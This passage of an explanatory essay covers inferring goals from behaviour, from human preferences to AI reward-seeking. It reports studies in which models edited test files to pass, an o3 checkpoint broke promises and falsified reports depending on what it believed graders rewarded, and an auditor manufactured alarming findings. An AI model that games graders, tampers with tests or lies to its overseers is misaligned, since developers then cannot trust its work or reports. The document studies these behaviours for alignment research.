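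A value may also rest on a mistake. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health. A machine could work out both what this person wants and what they would want if they knew the facts, but someone would still have to decide which of the two it should act on.

### Are preferences the right target?

All these remedies assume that people have preferences for a machine to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges that assumption because people have limited time and brainpower, hold some values that cannot be measured on a common scale, and often form preferences only when somebody asks.

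The objection about a common scale challenges the idea of a reward function itself. Suppose a woman cannot choose between a job abroad and staying near her elderly parents. If the two were exactly equal in value, an extra £100 a year would make her prefer the job. Many people in her position would still have no preference. A reward function cannot describe them, because it can represent a lack of preference only by giving both options the same value, and any improvement to one option would then make it the preferred one. An observer who fitted a softmax choice model to her decisions would infer a small difference in value and a lot of noise, and would miss the conflict.

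Smart and colleagues examined how far research on aligning AI with human values depends on preferences. Of the 94 papers they read from 2016 to 2024, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 91 per cent did not say whose values they meant. The figure for preferences is partly a result of how they chose the papers, because they started from four influential works on training models with human feedback and collected others that cited them, so papers about preferences were bound to be common. Their readers agreed in about 86 per cent of cases on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, but in only 51 per cent on whether it treated values as fixed or changing.

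In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people act much as a language model writes, by continuing a pattern. A person in effect answers "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", using what they have absorbed from their culture. On this account, people develop tastes in the process, and being rational means meeting a community's standards for giving reasons. Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives, but argue that their theory explains this without positing a reward.

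If Leibo and colleagues are right, the indifferent planner, which produces a person's policy whatever the reward, is closer to the truth than it seemed. De Font-Reaulx takes the opposite view, citing neuroscience studies in which expected value best explains human motivation. Leibo and colleagues hold that their theory can explain the same data as reward-based theories, and they prefer it because it is simpler. But the simplest explanation of people's behaviour may not be the best guide to helping them.

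The choice between the two accounts would affect what a machine is built to learn. In a restaurant the choice makes little difference, because a machine that has learned how waiters behave and one that has learned what the diner wants will both leave the sushi on the belt. But suppose custom requires a widow to wear black for a year, and she hates wearing it. A machine that had learned only what is appropriate would lay out the black dress, while one that had learned what she wants might lay out another. The second machine could not have learned her wish by watching her follow the custom.

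## Inferring the goals of AI systems from their behaviour

A machine that lays out the widow's black dress may have learned the mourning custom, her wishes, or only which choices scored well in training. Its developers would like to know which of these it learned before they put it in her house. They are now the observers, trying to infer the machine's goals from its behaviour.

Developers know the reward function used to train a model because they chose it, an advantage that someone observing a person lacks. But knowing the reward function does not tell them what goal the trained model pursues. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common whatever the reason for it, so a model can score well by pursuing any goal that agrees with the reward during training.

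### The coin and the end of the level

An early demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the end of the level and missed it.

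A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the wall give the same score in every training level, so the scores could not favour one goal over the other. Moving the coin distinguishes the two goals, just as swapping the wires distinguished the agent that wanted x from the one that liked button a. Developers can also move the coin during training. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed it at random, the less often the agent ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that a little variety is enough. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere.

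### When the reward itself is the goal

With language models, another goal is possible. When developers train a model on programming problems, an automatic grader scores each answer, often by running tests on the code. The model may learn to do what the user asked, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward and produce that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Varying the problems does not expose reward-seeking in the way that moving the coin exposed the earlier goal, because the grader also rewards correct answers to the new problems.

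A reward-seeker does not have to cheat. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, who supervised the work on reward-seeking, describes a model that sees how to fake its way through some tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the job properly, giving exactly the answer the developers wanted.

Varied training may encourage reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 problems. With 10 kinds of problem, it gets 100 chances to learn each kind, but with 100 kinds, it gets only 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful on all 1,000 problems in either case. In *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, this habit can come to dominate if the training is diverse enough, even if the habit is very rare at first.

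If the toy model is right, developers who vary training to rule out goals like "reach the wall" may be favouring a goal that such variation cannot rule out. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively, although knowing what training favours would still not tell developers what a particular model has learned.

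### What developers can do that other observers cannot

Developers can run a model from the same starting point as often as they like, and they can alter copies of it. The table shows which ambiguity each kind of access helps reduce.

| What developers can do | What it helps to separate | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model in new environments | goals that agreed during training | the model may recognise a test |
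| Change what it believes | what it wants from what it believes | the change may not take hold, or may alter more than the belief |
| Train copies to pursue a known goal | sound methods of inference from unsound ones | a planted goal may be shallower than one from long training |
| Inspect its internals | different reasons for the same behaviour | researchers may misread what they find |

None of the first three distinguishes a model that competently pursues a goal from one that has the opposite goal and always picks the worst option for achieving it. This hardly matters to developers who only want to forecast what a model will do, since both explanations lead to the same forecast.

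Running a model in many environments is now partly automated. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to investigate other models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. Its investigations scored 72.7 for quality, against 68.0 for a stronger model without this training. Under the first two rewards they tried, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They also cite a benchmark in which companies' auditing systems largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

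### Recovering a language model's reward

A language model suits the mathematics of IRL unusually well. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or part of a word. Each action adds to the text, so the observer knows the transitions exactly. Anyone who runs the model can also compute the probability of every action, which removes the error of estimating a policy from a sample.

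Softmax choice still leaves the reward ambiguous, so the logarithm of the model's own probabilities fits as a reward whatever the developers trained it to do. An observer also cannot distinguish a reward for a finished polite answer from small rewards for each word that makes such an answer more likely.

An observer who also has the model from before training can learn more. Developers often maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. If τ is the strength of the penalty, π₀ the original model and π the best possible result of this training, then for any two answers A and B to the same prompt

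r(A) − r(B) = τ [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

For example, if training raises the probability of a polite answer from 20 to 60 per cent and lowers that of a rude one from 20 to 5 per cent, the polite answer's reward is about 2.5τ higher than the rude one's. The formula applies only if training reached its optimum, and it leaves an unknown constant in the reward for each prompt.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) uses IRL to reconstruct the goals of a language model's training. Because different rewards can explain the same behaviour, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over possible objectives instead of a single reward. This is the first stage of a three-stage audit, which the paper applies separately to making a model less toxic and to helpfulness.

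A distribution over rewards can show how much remains uncertain, unlike a single answer. But if two rewards predict the same text, new text changes the probability of both by the same factor, so an observer who starts out thinking one is three times as likely as the other will still think so after a million examples.

Even an exact reconstruction of the training reward would not reveal the model's goal. In CoinRun, researchers knew the training reward, and the agent still ran past the coin. An inferred reward that correctly distinguishes toxic from harmless answers in ordinary cases could fail in the same way in unfamiliar ones.

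### Teaching copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. One way to do this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but models can treat such a statement as a test. In one transcript, a model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. The answer alone would have counted as evidence against reward-seeking.

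The researchers instead trained models on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, written as though a claim were true. They used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how AI models respond, because a model might copy the response. Hu, Wright and colleagues show in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that this risk is real, since documents that only discussed a model's tendency to cheat for reward could make it cheat more or less.

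Changing one belief at a time did not work. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) to ordinary loops. If it starts writing comprehensions, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership endorsed EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

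The solution was to make the grader's preferences conflict with the users'. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is the rate at which the first copy uses comprehensions minus the rate at which the second does.

In the simplest case, the log odds of a comprehension are b + g − u in the first copy and b − g + u in the second, where b is the model's existing habit, g is the pull of the grader's preference and u is the pull of the users'. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2(g − u), so the habit cancels out. A difference of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or that it gives them equal weight.

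Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it indicated that the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that copy's training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards users.

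They also tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On comprehensions, the average grader gap for one of them was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, the gap was 15 points with the training and 2 without it.

### What happened to o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three matters of programming style, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The differences in influence among those other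 parties changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

Another test examined honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap in log odds |
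|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task made little difference to the late checkpoint, which had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty stopped most of its lying, even though the leadership, according to the same documents, wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewards. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

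A larger gap could mean that the model has become more decisive rather than that its goal is stronger, because log odds, as with softmax choice, measure a preference only relative to noise. The gaps between the other parties changed little, but this is weak evidence against that explanation, because those gaps averaged close to zero and multiplying them would have left them there. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better or recall them more often because they reason for longer. They found that none adequately explains the rise.

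The evidence of a rise comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The documents may also have changed the copies in unintended ways. A negative result would be hard to interpret too, because the researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. For example, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour.

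A positive result does not show why the model seeks the grader's approval. The model may value approval for its own sake, or as a way to keep developers from modifying some other goal. Both motives produce a grader gap, but they could lead to different behaviour once the model believes that graders no longer have power over it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

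### Reading a goal from the inside

Researchers can record every number that a model computes and learn from those numbers, but they cannot simply look up its goal there and skip the behavioural tests. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, before and after extra training on a narrow subject. The differences reveal the subject even when the model is processing the first few words of random text. Knowing the subject does not establish the goal, because a model trained on documents about loops might show traces of loops whether it had learned to write them or to avoid them.

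Højmark and colleagues also describe evidence from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Researchers also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than the monitor's findings because it shows that the model was using the representation.

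A shorter account of the same project, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), treats both findings as evidence of grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model might think about the grader only because the grader's standards are a good clue to what the user wants. Suppressing the representation would lower that model's reward too.

Finding the representation also requires assumptions. Researchers commonly collect examples with and without a grader, label them, and look for a pattern of activations that separates the two groups. If every example with a grader also contains test files, the pattern may represent test files rather than the grader. This is the same problem as with the coin and the wall, and the remedy is also to vary the examples.

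Labelling neurons may be easier than researchers had assumed. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who found that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open model seemed to have one main function. Only 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures of concepts. But even a neuron that reliably tracked the grader's approval would not show whether the model treated approval as an end, as a way to protect another goal, or as evidence of what the user wanted.

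A model's written reasoning uses ordinary words for what it describes, but it can still be ambiguous. By the end of its capabilities training, o3 reasoned at length about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted. Some readers concluded that it sought only reward on the task in front of it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects this reading and concludes that "we can't tell what it is", because reasoning with so many layers is compatible with almost any goal.

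Examining a model's internals can still rule out explanations that observing its behaviour cannot. If two models give the same answers but only one uses a representation of the grader, suppressing that representation will affect only that model. To find out why the model uses it, researchers could convince a copy that grading has permanently ended and see which of its habits persist. They would also need evidence that the copy believed them, because a model that suspects a test may behave as if it believed them.
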